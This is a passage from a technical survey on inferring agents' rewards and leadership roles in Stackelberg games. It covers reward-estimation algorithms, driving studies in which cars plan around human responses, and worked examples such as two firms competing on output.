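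With a limited number of trajectories, sampling noise makes every $C_k$ appear to have full rank. RE-HG therefore discards the directions with small eigenvalues and gives the rest equal weight. Each round of the algorithm then runs as follows:

1. The follower learns its best response to the current commitment.
2. The leader records the follower's trajectories and infers a reward from them.
3. It combines this estimate with those from earlier rounds.
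4. It computes how a follower with the combined reward would behave, and simulates that follower.
5. It estimates the hypergradient from the simulation and updates its commitment.

Kusaka and colleagues compared RE-HG with a baseline that knew the true rewards and dynamics. In a game with three states, the leader earned 1 each time the follower went from $S_0$ to $S_1$, while the follower wanted to pass through $S_1$ to $S_2$. The leader could force the follower back from $S_1$ to $S_0$, which gave the leader another chance to earn its reward but reduced the follower's reward by 1. If the leader always did this, the follower would learn to go straight from $S_0$ to $S_2$, and the leader would earn nothing. RE-HG and the baseline both learned to let the follower through almost every time. A version without the influence term learned to force the follower back almost every time and did much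 worse.

The inferred rewards in this game correlated fairly weakly with the true ones, although the gradients pointed in nearly the same direction. Kusaka and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to errors in parts of the game that nobody visited. These errors don't matter for a small improvement to the current commitment, but they could matter to an observer trying to infer the leader's reward, because a very different commitment might have led the follower into those parts.

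In another test, the leader chose the insulation and airflow of an eight-zone building, and the follower ran the heating and cooling. A version of RE-HG that inferred the follower's reward only once, at the start, produced gradients with magnitudes around $10^7$, compared with about 10 for the full method, and ended with a much lower return. That version lacked both the combined estimates and the removal of small eigenvalues, so the comparison doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

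RE-HG even outperformed the full-knowledge baseline on this task, though Kusaka and colleagues stress that its gradients were not more accurate. The true reward changed so steeply that the exact gradients, with magnitudes around $10^3$, led the baseline into a poor local optimum, which RE-HG avoided because its estimate was smoother. In a third task, the leader tried to make a system oscillate around one point while the follower tried to hold it at another. RE-HG performed about as well as the baseline, and its gradients and inferred rewards stayed close to the true ones for most of training.

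The theory assumes that the follower responds optimally and that the list of features is correct. RE-HG also needs a simulator or a model of the environment to predict how the follower would behave. Each result comes from only three or five training runs.

### Cars that plan for a driver's response

The leader-follower assumption has been influential in autonomous driving research since Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) used it in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* to plan a car's manoeuvres around a human driver. Their car predicted how the driver would react to each of its possible plans. Cars that instead treat other drivers as moving obstacles tend to drive defensively, because they plan only to stay out of the way.

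Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, gives three reasons for not modelling the driver as playing an equilibrium. Computing one is intractable, the game has many equilibria when the two rewards differ, and people don't solve games when they carry out everyday tasks. The model instead assumes that the driver takes the car's plan as given and best responds to it. If $u_R$ and $u_H$ are the control sequences of the car and the human, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ their total rewards from the starting state, then

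$$u_H^*(u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H}R_H(u_R,u_H),\qquad u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R}R_R\big(u_R,u_H^*(u_R)\big).$$

The same structure works with other models of the follower. In a handover study that Dragan describes, the robot assumed that people would take an object with whatever grasp was most comfortable at that moment. It then chose how to hold the object so that this grasp would also be comfortable when they put the object down.

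The researchers in the driving study inferred the human's reward before any planning took place. As Sadigh (2017) reports in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, they recorded one person driving in a simulator among several autonomous cars. They modelled the reward as a weighted sum of five features: distance from the edges of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, speed, heading, and closeness to other cars. They then used maximum entropy IRL to find the weights that made the recorded driving most probable. The other cars followed routes computed in advance, so they were actually committed to their policies, and the driver faced a single-agent problem.

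To improve its plan, the car needs to know how the human's best response changes with $u_R$. At the best response, the derivative of $R_H$ with respect to $u_H$ is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $u_R$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}=-\left[\frac{\partial^2R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}.$$

For example, suppose a driver chooses a speed $h$ behind a car travelling at speed $r$, and has the reward $-(h-30)^2-w(h-r)^2$. The formula gives $w/(1+w)$ as the change in $h$ per unit change in $r$. If $w=1$, the driver slows down by 1 when the car ahead slows down by 2. An observer who had inferred $w=3$ would expect the driver to slow down by 1.5.

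Ten people took part in the user study, driving in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. All had driving licences and at least two years' experience. In the control condition, the car was rewarded for driving fast and avoiding collisions. In the experimental conditions, it was also rewarded for getting the human to do something specific. The $F$ and $\chi^2$ values below measure the difference between conditions relative to the variation in the data.

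| The car's added goal | Its manoeuvre | Effect on the human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Make the human slow down | Merged in front | Lower squared speed: $F(1,160)=228.54$, $p<0.0001$ |
| Make the human move left or right | Blocked two lanes | Moved in the intended direction: $F(2,227)=55.58$, $p<0.0001$ |
| Make the human cross an intersection first | Backed up slightly | Crossed first more often: $\chi^2(1,129)=106.41$, $p<0.0001$ |

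The optimisation produced these manoeuvres because the model predicted that drivers would respond to them. Nobody had programmed them as signals. The real drivers moved in the predicted directions but didn't match a simulated driver who followed the model exactly.

The study is good evidence that a rough model of a driver's reward is enough to influence drivers in a simulator, but weaker evidence for the leader-follower model itself. Dragan's summary says the comparison car treated the person as an obstacle, but in Sadigh's account the cars in the two conditions had different goals. The results therefore don't show how much of the effect depended on predicting the drivers' responses. They also don't test whether the inferred reward was correct, since many reward functions would predict that people brake when a car merges in front of them.

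The car also committed to its plans less firmly than the theory assumes. It carried out only the first step of each plan before computing a new one, and nobody told the drivers what the plan was. Sadigh justifies the assumption that drivers knew the plan by arguing that the planning horizon is short enough for them to guess what the car is about to do. Sadigh also expects the model to fail in adversarial situations.

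The method used one person's driving to represent everyone's, although some drivers brake for a merging car and others don't. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) extended the method so that the car estimates each driver's reward on the road, partly by choosing manoeuvres that test how the driver reacts.

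## Learning a follower's reward by choosing what to commit to

Suppose the guard wants to learn how much the dock is worth to the robot. As in the previous section, the robot tries to enter only if the guard blocks less than $d/(1+d)$ of the time, where $d$ is the robot's reward per step on the dock. The guard can announce what fraction of the time it will block, watch whether the robot tries to enter, and then announce a different fraction. If $d$ is 2, four such commitments are enough for a fair estimate.

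| Guard blocks | Robot's response | What the guard learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 of the time | Tries to enter | $d$ is at least 1 |
| 3/4 | Stays in the hall | $d$ is at most 3 |
| 5/8 | Tries to enter | $d$ is at least 1.67 |
| 11/16 | Stays in the hall | $d$ is at most 2.2 |

If the guard always commits to blocking half the time, an observer can learn only that $d$ is at least 1, however long they watch. A learner who is also the leader can learn more about $d$ by choosing which commitments to make.

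### One commitment per leader action

Repeated halving works well with one unknown but can fail badly in larger games. A follower that best responds exactly reveals only which action it prefers against each commitment. Some action may be its best response to only a tiny fraction of the leader's possible mixtures, and the leader may need a great many attempts to find that fraction. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work by Letchford and colleagues and by Peng and colleagues, in which learning the best commitment can take exponentially many queries in the worst case.

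Wu and colleagues prove that the problem is much easier if the follower makes mistakes. Suppose the leader has $m$ actions, the follower has $n$, and the follower uses the Boltzmann rule with a known $\beta$. If the leader can see the exact probabilities of the follower's actions, $m$ commitments are enough, however large $n$ is.

The argument is short if the leader commits to one action at a time. Let $v_{ij}$ be the follower's payoff when the leader plays $i$ and the follower plays $j$. If the leader commits to $i$ and the follower then plays $j$ with probability $y_j$,

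$$\frac1\beta\ln\frac{y_j}{y_k}=v_{ij}-v_{ik}.$$

Each commitment gives $n-1$ independent differences, so $m$ commitments give $m(n-1)$. Mixed commitments work too if they are linearly independent. Put them in the rows of a matrix $X$, the follower's payoffs in a matrix $V$ and its response probabilities in a matrix $Y$. Then

$$V=\tfrac1\beta X^{-1}\big(\ln Y+c\,\mathbf 1^{\top}\big),$$

where $c$ contains one unknown constant per commitment.

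These constants are the $m$ numbers that the leader can't recover. As with the two noisy hunters, the follower's choices don't show how much it benefits from the leader's action, so the leader never learns which action the follower would like it to take. This makes no difference to a leader who only wants to predict responses, but it would matter to one who cared about the follower's welfare.

The leader also needs to know $\beta$ to measure the payoffs. Wu and colleagues take it as given, citing experiments with people that put it between 4 and 16 for payoffs scaled between 0 and 1. A leader who assumes 8 when the true value is 4 will infer payoff differences half their true size. It will still predict the follower's choices correctly if it keeps using 8, because those choices depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the payoffs.

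Wu and colleagues give a game in which the size of a mistake changes what the leader should do.

| | Follower: A | Follower: B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: Top | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| Leader: Bottom | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

A follower that best responds exactly always plays B, so the leader should play Bottom. With $\beta=8$, the follower plays A 31% of the time, and the leader earns about −30 from Bottom and 32 from Top. If the follower's reward for A were 1 lower than for B, instead of 0.1 lower, it would play A only about once in 3,000 rounds, and Bottom would again be the better choice. The leader can't learn which difference is correct by observing exact best responses, because the follower would play B in both cases.

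### How many responses the leader needs

A leader usually sees actions, not probabilities, and has to estimate the probabilities by repeating each commitment. Wu and colleagues show that the number of responses needed is of order

$$\frac{m\ln(mn/\delta)}{\rho\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With probability $1-\delta$, the average error per payoff is then at most about $\varepsilon/\beta$, after shifting each row to give the best fit. The probability of the follower's rarest action under the commitments used is $\rho$. The paper estimates $\rho$ at around $1/n$ for typical noise levels, so the number of responses needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the payoff table.

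For a fixed error in the payoffs, the bound is proportional to $1/(\beta^2\rho)$. In the Up/Down game of the previous section, the follower's better action is worth 1 more than the other, whichever action the leader takes. The bound then depends on the follower's noise as follows.

| $\beta$ | Follower's mistakes | Responses needed, relative to $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 5 times as many |
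| 2 | 12% | – |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 105 times as many |

At $\beta=0.5$ the follower's payoffs have little influence on its choices. At $\beta=10$ it makes one mistake in 22,000 rounds, so the leader waits a long time to see one.

The choice of commitments also matters. In Wu and colleagues' basic method, PURE, the leader commits to each of its actions in turn, never to a mixture. One reason is that similar mixtures magnify errors. In the previous section, an observer worked out the follower's payoffs from commitments to playing Down 50% and 68% of the time. If the two payoff differences measured there were each wrong by 0.01, the inferred payoffs could be wrong by 0.05 and 0.07. If the leader instead committed to Up and then to Down, the errors would stay at 0.01. A follower may also misjudge the probabilities in a mixture, and a regulator or an online shop can't change its policies thousands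 of times.

But pure commitments are a poor choice when the follower is nearly rational, because its preferred action is then so much better than the others that it hardly ever picks another. If the responses concentrate on a single action, a variant called PURE-Exp replaces the commitment with an even blend of the old one and a random mixture, which may bring the follower's options closer in value.

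Wu and colleagues tested these methods on random games with simulated followers, because the existing data on human players were proprietary and too limited for a method that chooses its own queries. The games had ten actions per player and $\beta=8$ unless the test varied them, and each result averages five games. PURE's estimates improved steadily for values of $\beta$ from 0.5 to 16. With ten million responses, the error grew almost linearly with the number of leader actions. Wu and colleagues say the theorem predicts exactly this, but for a fixed number of responses, the theorem's bound grows only roughly as the square root of the number of leader actions.

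The most useful comparison fixed the total number of responses at a million. PURE divided them among ten commitments, while the alternative divided them among random commitments, numbering from a hundred to a million. PURE was much more accurate, especially with noisier followers. For the two largest sets of random commitments, the researchers had to switch to a weaker optimisation method, which may explain part of the gap there. PURE-Exp improved on PURE for fairly rational followers, but it too became less accurate as $\beta$ rose further.

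A leader who knows the structure of the game needs fewer commitments. In a security game, a defender protects target $j$ with probability $x_j$, and an attacker who picks that target gets $w_jx_j+b_j$. With $n$ targets there are $2n$ unknowns, but the attacker's choices can determine only $2n-1$, because adding the same amount to every $b_j$ doesn't change those choices. Each commitment gives $n-1$ equations, so two commitments give one equation too few and three can be enough. Haghtalab and colleagues had already proved that three are enough. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, using this structure made the estimates improve much faster.

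Payoffs learned from a noisy follower can also guide a commitment against a perfectly rational one with the same payoffs. But the best commitment often leaves a rational follower indifferent, so if the estimated payoffs are slightly wrong, it could choose an action the leader didn't intend. Wu and colleagues therefore lean slightly towards a commitment that makes the desired response clearly best. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total error in the estimated payoffs, and suppose that for every follower action, some commitment makes it best by at least $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is more than $5\varepsilon$ and the leader's payoffs are between 0 and 1, the leader loses at most $6\varepsilon/(\sigma-2\varepsilon)$. In the Up/Down game $\sigma$ is 1, so with $\varepsilon=0.01$ the leader would play Down 51.5% of the time instead of 50%, which lowers its payoff by 0.015. The theorem doesn't cover the Top/Bottom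 game, where no commitment makes A the follower's best action.

### The leader's policy as an environment

In games that last more than one round, the leader's commitment also determines where the follower's actions lead. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a leader and a follower who share a reward function that only the follower knows. For example, a helper unlocks doors in a maze for a person trying to reach a target, but the helper doesn't know where the target is. At the start of each episode, the helper announces which doors it will unlock. The person then faces a single-agent problem in the resulting maze.

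If the follower best responds and the leader sees the follower's whole policy, the shared reward, which depends only on the state, must satisfy Ng and Russell's inequalities in the MDP that the leader's policy induces. Each new commitment adds another set of inequalities. Since they are all linear in the reward, a linear program can find a reward that satisfies every set. As in single-agent IRL, the scale of the reward and any constant added to it remain unknown, but neither affects the two agents' optimal policies.

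How much more the leader can learn depends on its control over the transitions. Suppose the follower makes one choice and the episode ends where it arrives, which is A, B or C, with rewards 0, 1 and 3. The leader offers a choice between B for certain and a gamble that leads to C with probability $z$ and to A otherwise. If the follower refuses the gamble at $z=0.3$ and accepts it at $z=0.35$, the reward for B must lie between 30% and 35% of the way from A's to C's. The leader can narrow this range as far as it likes by testing values of $z$ in between.

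Kleine Büning and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that if the leader can give the follower any transition probabilities, there is a single commitment for which some optimal response fits only the true reward, up to scale and a constant. In the proof, one of the follower's actions always leads to a uniformly random state. The other shifts the probabilities so that the follower is indifferent between the two actions in every state but one. In the example, this is like offering the gamble at exactly $z=1/3$ in two states and seeing the follower choose B in one and the gamble in the other. The proof therefore works only if the follower breaks ties in a particular way.

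Kleine Büning and colleagues call the condition on transitions very strong, and few real leaders would meet it. For example, a guard in a doorway can decide whether the robot gets through, but can't change where the door leads. The leader would also need to know the true reward to construct the ideal commitment. It can still use the theorem to check a guess, by committing as if the guess were right and seeing whether the follower's response rules out every other reward.

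Their practical algorithm doesn't need this power. Each episode runs as follows:

1. The leader commits to a policy and observes the follower's response.
2. It adds the new inequalities to those from earlier episodes.
3. It finds a reward that satisfies all of them by maximising a randomly chosen linear objective.
4. It computes the best joint policy for that reward and commits to its own half in the next episode.

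The leader can safely commit to its half of a joint policy here because a best-responding follower with the same reward will do at least as well as the other half would have. The algorithm learns when the follower's response contradicts its current guess about the reward, but it never chooses a commitment to gain information.

The average loss per episode converges to zero if every guess that leads to bad cooperation conflicts with at least one of the follower's optimal responses, and if the follower breaks ties at random. The first condition can fail. For example, a helper who wrongly believes there is nothing behind a door might never unlock it, and the person's path through the rest of the maze might fit that belief.

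Kleine Büning and colleagues tested the algorithm in Maze-Maker, where the two agents move a cart around a 7-by-7 grid to collect three rewards worth 1, 2 and 3. The leader unlocks two of the four doors around the cart at each step, and the follower chooses a direction. With 49 positions and eight possible sets of remaining rewards, the game has 392 states. They also tested it on random MDPs with 200 states and four actions per agent. In both settings, its loss per episode fell well below that of a standard IRL method within a few episodes.

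In a second, more realistic test, the follower chose noisily with $\beta=10$, and the leader didn't know $\beta$ and saw only one trajectory per episode, about ten steps long on average. A Bayesian version of the method estimated the reward and $\beta$ together. Its estimates kept improving with more data and again beat those of standard IRL, which improved more slowly.

In each test, the standard method used responses to only one randomly chosen policy. The results are good evidence that varied environments help. They don't show how much the leader gained by using what it had learned to choose them, because no baseline had the leader commit to a new random policy in each episode.

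### Planning with a follower who makes mistakes

A noisy follower is more informative but makes the leader's planning harder. If the follower acts optimally and shares the leader's reward, one commitment is best from every starting state, and dynamic programming can find it. Kleine Büning and colleagues state in Theorem 3 that such a commitment may not exist if the follower instead chooses actions with probabilities that rise with their value, as in the Boltzmann rule.

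Their counterexample is easy to check with numbers. The follower first chooses between a place worth 3 to both agents and a junction, where the leader chooses between rewards of 1 and 0. We ignore discounting and let $\beta=1$.

| Leader's choice at the junction | Follower goes to the junction | Expected reward from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% of the time | 2.76 |
| 0 | 5% of the time | 2.86 |

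The leader's best commitment depends on where the episode begins. If it begins at the start state, the leader should commit to give up the reward at the junction, because this makes the follower less likely to go there by mistake. If it begins at the junction, the leader should take the reward of 1.

The researchers ignore this difficulty when planning and look for one policy for all states, but they allow for the follower's mistakes. Their method keeps two estimates of each state's value: what the follower expects if it acts optimally from then on, and what the pair will actually earn given the follower's mistakes. In both environments this did better than committing to half of the best joint policy. The advantage was largest with very noisy followers and had almost disappeared at $\beta=20$.

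### When the human teaches

In interactive IRL, the follower tries to maximize its reward in the current episode. A person who knows that the helper is learning might act differently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a human and a robot that share the human's reward function, which only the human knows. The human therefore has a reason to give up some reward now if this helps the robot choose better later.

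In one example, the human values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. It initially considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Suppose $\theta=0.49$. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the human, and one item of each kind is worth 1, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead made one of each, giving up 0.02, the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

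Two staples followed by 90 more are worth $92(1-\theta)$, while one of each followed by 50 of each are worth 51. So the human should make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A human who ignored the robot would make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5. An observer who saw one of each and assumed the human was maximising immediate reward would conclude that $\theta$ is 0.5 and rule out the true value of 0.49. The inequalities in interactive IRL could exclude the true reward in the same way if the follower were teaching.

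The error is harmless in this example, since a robot that believes $\theta=0.5$ also makes 50 of each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that teaching can help such a robot in a larger problem too. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid, and the robot used maximum entropy IRL to infer the reward before acting alone. The human either maximized reward or followed a path whose features resembled those the robot would expect under the true reward. In one case, the reward-maximizing human went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teaching human visited both good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot lost significantly less reward after being taught.

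They also varied how rational the robot expected the human to be, and the robot did best with an intermediate setting. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing. If it expected perfect behaviour, many different rewards led to the same predicted path, and the human could not show it which was right.

In theory, the human and the robot could do even better by agreeing on how to communicate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of policies needs to track only the current state and the robot's beliefs about the reward. Finding this pair then becomes a single-agent problem with a hidden state, which is still hard but much easier than the general two-agent problem. They acknowledge that a real human and robot would first have to coordinate on compatible policies, and they leave that problem to future work.

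### A learner with its own goal

Mao and colleagues allow the learner's reward and the other agent's to differ in any way, whereas the helper and the robot above want what the human wants. Their algorithm, BISIRL, has two loops. In the inner loop, the learner plays its current policy against the expert (the agent whose reward it wants to infer) and fits a reward to the expert's behaviour by maximum likelihood. In the outer loop, the learner changes its policy to earn more reward, taking into account how the change will affect the reward it infers.

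BISIRL collects new demonstrations each time its policy changes. This fixes a weakness of the conventional baseline, which learned from an expert responding to an untrained partner. However, like the algorithm of Kleine Büning and colleagues, BISIRL gets varied demonstrations as a by-product of trying to earn reward.

The outer loop needs a hypergradient, and computing it exactly takes time quadratic in the episode's length. Mao and colleagues approximate it by nudging all the parameters at once in a random direction and then in the opposite one, which takes only linear time. They prove that the average squared size of the hypergradient falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$ over $K$ rounds, so the learner approaches a point where small changes no longer help, though it may not be the best point.

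The table compares BISIRL with policies computed from the true rewards and with a version of Kleine Büning and colleagues' cooperative method that assumes both agents have the same reward.

| Scenario and agent | True rewards | BISIRL | Shared reward assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, robot (learner) | −20.22 | −21.09 | −54.20 |
| Navigation, human | −12.98 | −13.16 | −38.09 |
| Security, learner | −16.96 | −17.38 | −21.68 |
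| StarCraft, both | 19.01 | 18.87 | 18.94 |
| Hidden target, team (learner) | 5.03 | 4.84 | 7.59 |
| Hidden target, adversary | −18.91 | −19.53 | −13.05 |

The assumption that agents share a reward works well in StarCraft, where it's true, and very badly when a robot and a human are trying to get past each other. In the hidden-target game, both sides score higher under this assumption than with the true rewards. As with the conventional baseline, these scores are weak evidence of how the team would do against a real adversary.

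### Commitments chosen to separate hypotheses

A leader can also act mainly to learn the follower's objective. In *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games*, Ward, Yu and colleagues (2023) consider a leader who has a short list of hypotheses about that objective and wants to find the right one quickly. For example, a driving assistant may have past data showing that some drivers go slower than it recommends, some follow its advice and some go faster.

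In a one-dimensional version, the three types of driver multiply the recommended speed by 0.85, 1 or 1.15, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 0.15 metres per second. If the assistant recommends 1 metre per second, the average speeds of neighbouring types differ by one standard deviation, and a typical observation changes the odds between them by a factor of about 1.6. If it recommends 2, they differ by two standard deviations and the factor is about 7.4, but if it recommends standing still, all three types have the same average speed and the odds don't change.

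Ward and colleagues extend this to whole trajectories. The follower tries to track some linear function of the leader's path without using too much effort, and it chooses noisily. If the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, its position at time $t$ under hypothesis $i$ has a normal distribution with mean $\xi^i_t$ and covariance $\Lambda^i_t$, both of which the leader can compute in advance. The leader then chooses its path to maximise

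$$\min_{i<j}\sum_t(\xi^i_t-\xi^j_t)^{\top}\big[(\Lambda^i_t)^{-1}+(\Lambda^j_t)^{-1}\big](\xi^i_t-\xi^j_t),$$

with a small penalty for jerky control. The minimum makes the leader concentrate on the two hypotheses that are hardest to tell apart. The optimisation method may find only a local optimum. After each observation, the leader updates the probability of every hypothesis by Bayes' rule and plans again. The objective ignores these probabilities, so the leader may go on separating two hypotheses that it has already ruled out.

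They tested the method in two simulated games, each with three hypotheses and 100 runs. In the first, the leader controlled three rovers and had to work out which one the follower was chasing. The optimised paths sent the rovers in different directions, and the leader's beliefs came orders of magnitude closer to the truth than with random paths. In the second, the assistant had to identify a driver's type on an L-shaped road. The method had a clear advantage only after the first six seconds, because the road left the assistant less room to provoke different responses.

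Comparing against random paths tests the choice of commitments more directly than Maze-Maker did, because both leaders kept moving and only one chose its movements to gain information. But the simulated followers behaved exactly according to one of the leader's three hypotheses. If none of the hypotheses is correct, a leader using Bayes' rule can still become nearly certain of a wrong one. The method also doesn't account for collisions or for followers that deceive the leader.

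### Paying for information

The leader's only task in those tests was to learn the follower's reward. *Strategic Inference in Stackelberg Games* (Hu, Ralston and colleagues, 2025) gives the leader a second task and replaces the list of hypotheses with an unknown number $M$, which can take any value. The follower sees the leader's whole path and then tries to track $M$ times that path.

A one-step version shows the trade-off. The leader moves to position $x$, and the follower ends up at $Mx$ plus noise with variance 1. Dividing the follower's position by $x$ gives an estimate of $M$ with variance $1/x^2$, so the leader learns more about $M$ by moving further from zero. But its task is to be at position $F$, and it incurs a penalty of $(x-F)^2$ for missing it.

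Hu and colleagues consider two ways of adding information to the leader's objective. One penalises the variance of the estimate, and the other rewards Fisher information, which here is $x^2$. If $\lambda$ is the weight on information, the leader minimises one of

$$(x-F)^2+\frac{\lambda}{x^2},\qquad (x-F)^2-\lambda x^2.$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, a leader who maximises Fisher information goes to $2F$, twice as far as its task requires. If $F$ is zero, it stays at zero and learns nothing, whereas a leader who minimises the variance moves 0.84 away. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the Fisher objective has no solution, because the information gained by going further always outweighs the loss on the task.

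The Fisher version is easier to solve. For the full continuous-time game, Hu and colleagues derive equations for the leader's best control among those that depend only on its current position and two running summaries of its past. They can guarantee a solution only for short games, but the equations also had one in their test, which may have exceeded the guaranteed length. As a check, they trained a neural network that could use a much richer record of the path. The network reached an objective value of −0.004768, compared with −0.004823 for the equations (lower is better), so the extra information did not improve the result.

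The information that a path provides doesn't depend on $M$. The leader can therefore plan its control rule before it has seen anything and reuse it in later rounds. It can then average the estimates, giving more weight to the more informative rounds. The guard in the example at the start couldn't do this, because the most informative blocking frequency depended on the robot's reward.

This works only if the leader knows the follower's dynamics and how the follower weighs accuracy against effort. The follower knows that the leader exists but not that the leader is trying to learn $M$. The follower randomises its actions to hide its intentions, but in this continuous-time model only its average action affects its position, so the randomness does not hide $M$.

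## When the assumed roles are wrong

Suppose two firms sell the same product. They produce $q_1$ and $q_2$ units, and the price is $12-q_1-q_2$. An observer sees the outputs and wants to infer the firms' costs per unit, $c_1$ and $c_2$, which stand in for unknown rewards. Firm 1's profit is $(12-q_1-q_2-c_1)\,q_1$, and firm 2's has the same form.

If the firms choose at the same time, each treats the other's output as fixed. Setting the derivative of each firm's profit with respect to its own output to zero gives

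$$c_1=12-2q_1-q_2,\qquad c_2=12-q_1-2q_2.$$

If firm 1 leads, firm 2 still treats $q_1$ as fixed, so the second equation stays the same. Solving it for $q_2$ gives $q_2=(12-c_2-q_1)/2$, so firm 2 makes half a unit less for every extra unit that firm 1 makes. An extra unit from firm 1 therefore lowers the price by 1/2 instead of 1, and firm 1's condition becomes

$$c_1=12-1.5q_1-q_2.$$

If firm 2 leads, the same equations apply with the firms swapped. The table gives the costs $(c_1,c_2)$ that each assumption implies for two pairs of outputs.

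| Observed outputs | Simultaneous choice | Firm 1 leads | Firm 2 leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| (6, 3) | (−3, 0) | (0, 0) | (−3, 1.5) |

Three explanations fit outputs of (4, 4), and all of them imply sensible costs. Watching the same market for longer doesn't help tell them apart, because the firms would produce (4, 4) every time under each one.

When firm 1 leads and neither firm has any costs, firm 1 produces 6 units and firm 2 produces 3. An observer who assumed simultaneous choice would infer a cost of −3 for firm 1, as if someone paid it 3 for every unit it made. Firm 1 produces more as leader because it expects firm 2 to cut back, but the observer attributes the extra output to low costs. Firm 2's inferred cost is still correct, since firm 2 best responds in both cases. If the observer assumes that firm 2 leads, that cost is wrong too.

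The negative cost is a useful warning that the assumed roles may be wrong, but it doesn't always appear. If firm 1 leads and has a cost of 2, the outputs are (4, 4), and an observer who assumed simultaneous choice would infer that firm 1's cost is zero and see nothing odd.

Now suppose demand grows, so that the price is $18-q_1-q_2$. Firms that choose simultaneously and have no costs will produce (6, 6). If firm 1 leads and has a cost of 2, the outputs will be (7, 5.5). Whatever the firms' costs, raising the intercept from 12 to 18 adds 2 to each firm's output under simultaneous choice, but adds 3 to a leader's output and 1.5 to a follower's. An observer can therefore infer the roles from the change in outputs, and then use the roles and outputs to infer the costs.

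One observation can't separate role from reward, but observing the same agents under different conditions can, as long as their roles and rewards stay the same. An observer who allowed costs to change could still explain (7, 5.5) by simultaneous choice, by assuming that firm 1's cost fell from 0 to −1.5.

### Inferring who leads

Traffic has no fixed order of moves, so researchers who model it as a leader-follower game have to choose one. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019), the roles can represent traffic rules, such as right of way for the car that arrives first. *Game-theoretic Energy Management Strategies With Interacting Agents in Formula 1* (2024) gives the leader role to the car behind, because the attacking driver has more influence on what happens. The controller in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous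 Driving* (2026) takes the role as an input that someone has to set.

Khan and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Leadership Inference for Multi-Agent Interactions*, infer the leader from the agents' movements instead. They point out that being in front or driving aggressively doesn't make a driver the leader. A driver being tailgated might speed up or give way out of caution, but might also slow down, knowing the tailgater won't risk a collision.

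Their method, the Stackelberg Leadership Filter, keeps a large set of guesses, or particles. Each particle contains a guess about the two agents' positions and speeds and a guess about who leads. At every time step, the filter does the following:

1. It lets each particle switch leaders with a small probability, 2% in the experiments.
2. It solves the leader-follower game from the particle's previous state, with the particle's leader, to predict where the agents should be now.
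3. It gives more weight to particles whose predictions are close to the noisy observation.
4. It adds up the weights of the particles that name each agent as leader, which gives the probability that this agent leads.

The first test was a game in which a shepherd tries to bring a sheep close to a barn while the sheep tries to stay close to the shepherd. The shepherd led in all 100 simulated runs. The filter initially identified the sheep as the leader, then gave the shepherd a high probability from about 1.5 to 3.5 seconds, and its estimate was completely uncertain after 4.5 seconds. Khan and Fridovich-Keil blame the early mistake on the filter's planning horizon of 1.5 seconds, which was too short for leadership to affect the predicted paths much. By the end, the agents were near the barn, where random disturbances affected their motion more than their own choices did.

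They also tried two driving scenarios in which the true leader was unknown. When one car overtook another, the probability of leading shifted from the car originally in front to the overtaking car. When two lanes merged, the filter identified the car that started ahead and merged first as the leader, even though that car merged later than its assumed objective implied. These results match what people would expect from right-of-way rules, but they don't show that either car was influencing the other. In the overtaking scenario, the car in front drove at a constant speed throughout and never reacted to anything.

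The filter assumes that the observer already knows both agents' objectives. In the two-firm market, an observer with that knowledge could tell from the outputs which firm leads, if either does. If both costs are zero, the outputs are (4, 4) when the firms choose simultaneously, (6, 3) when firm 1 leads and (3, 6) when firm 2 leads. Khan and Fridovich-Keil note that methods exist for inferring objectives, but that inferring them together with leadership may be too slow to compute. The two-firm example shows that it may also be impossible with the available data, regardless of computing power. The filter also has no option for simultaneous choice, so a probability near one half could mean either that the data are uninformative or that neither agent leads.

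Updates are already too slow for a self-driving car, which needs one in under 0.1 seconds. In the shepherd game, each update took about 0.8 seconds with 50 particles. The researchers expect that running the particles in parallel and using a faster game solver would bring updates under that limit.

The number of possible hierarchies grows exponentially with the number of agents. *TSC* (2026), a method for training simulated drivers, uses local roles instead. At each step, every car estimates the probability that it should yield to each neighbour, and treats the neighbour as a leader if that probability is clearly above one half. *CAREER* (Fridovich-Keil, 2025), a poster about a newer project, lists uncertain hierarchy and uncertain rationality together as a key challenge in inferring the structure of such interactions.

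### Drivers who change roles

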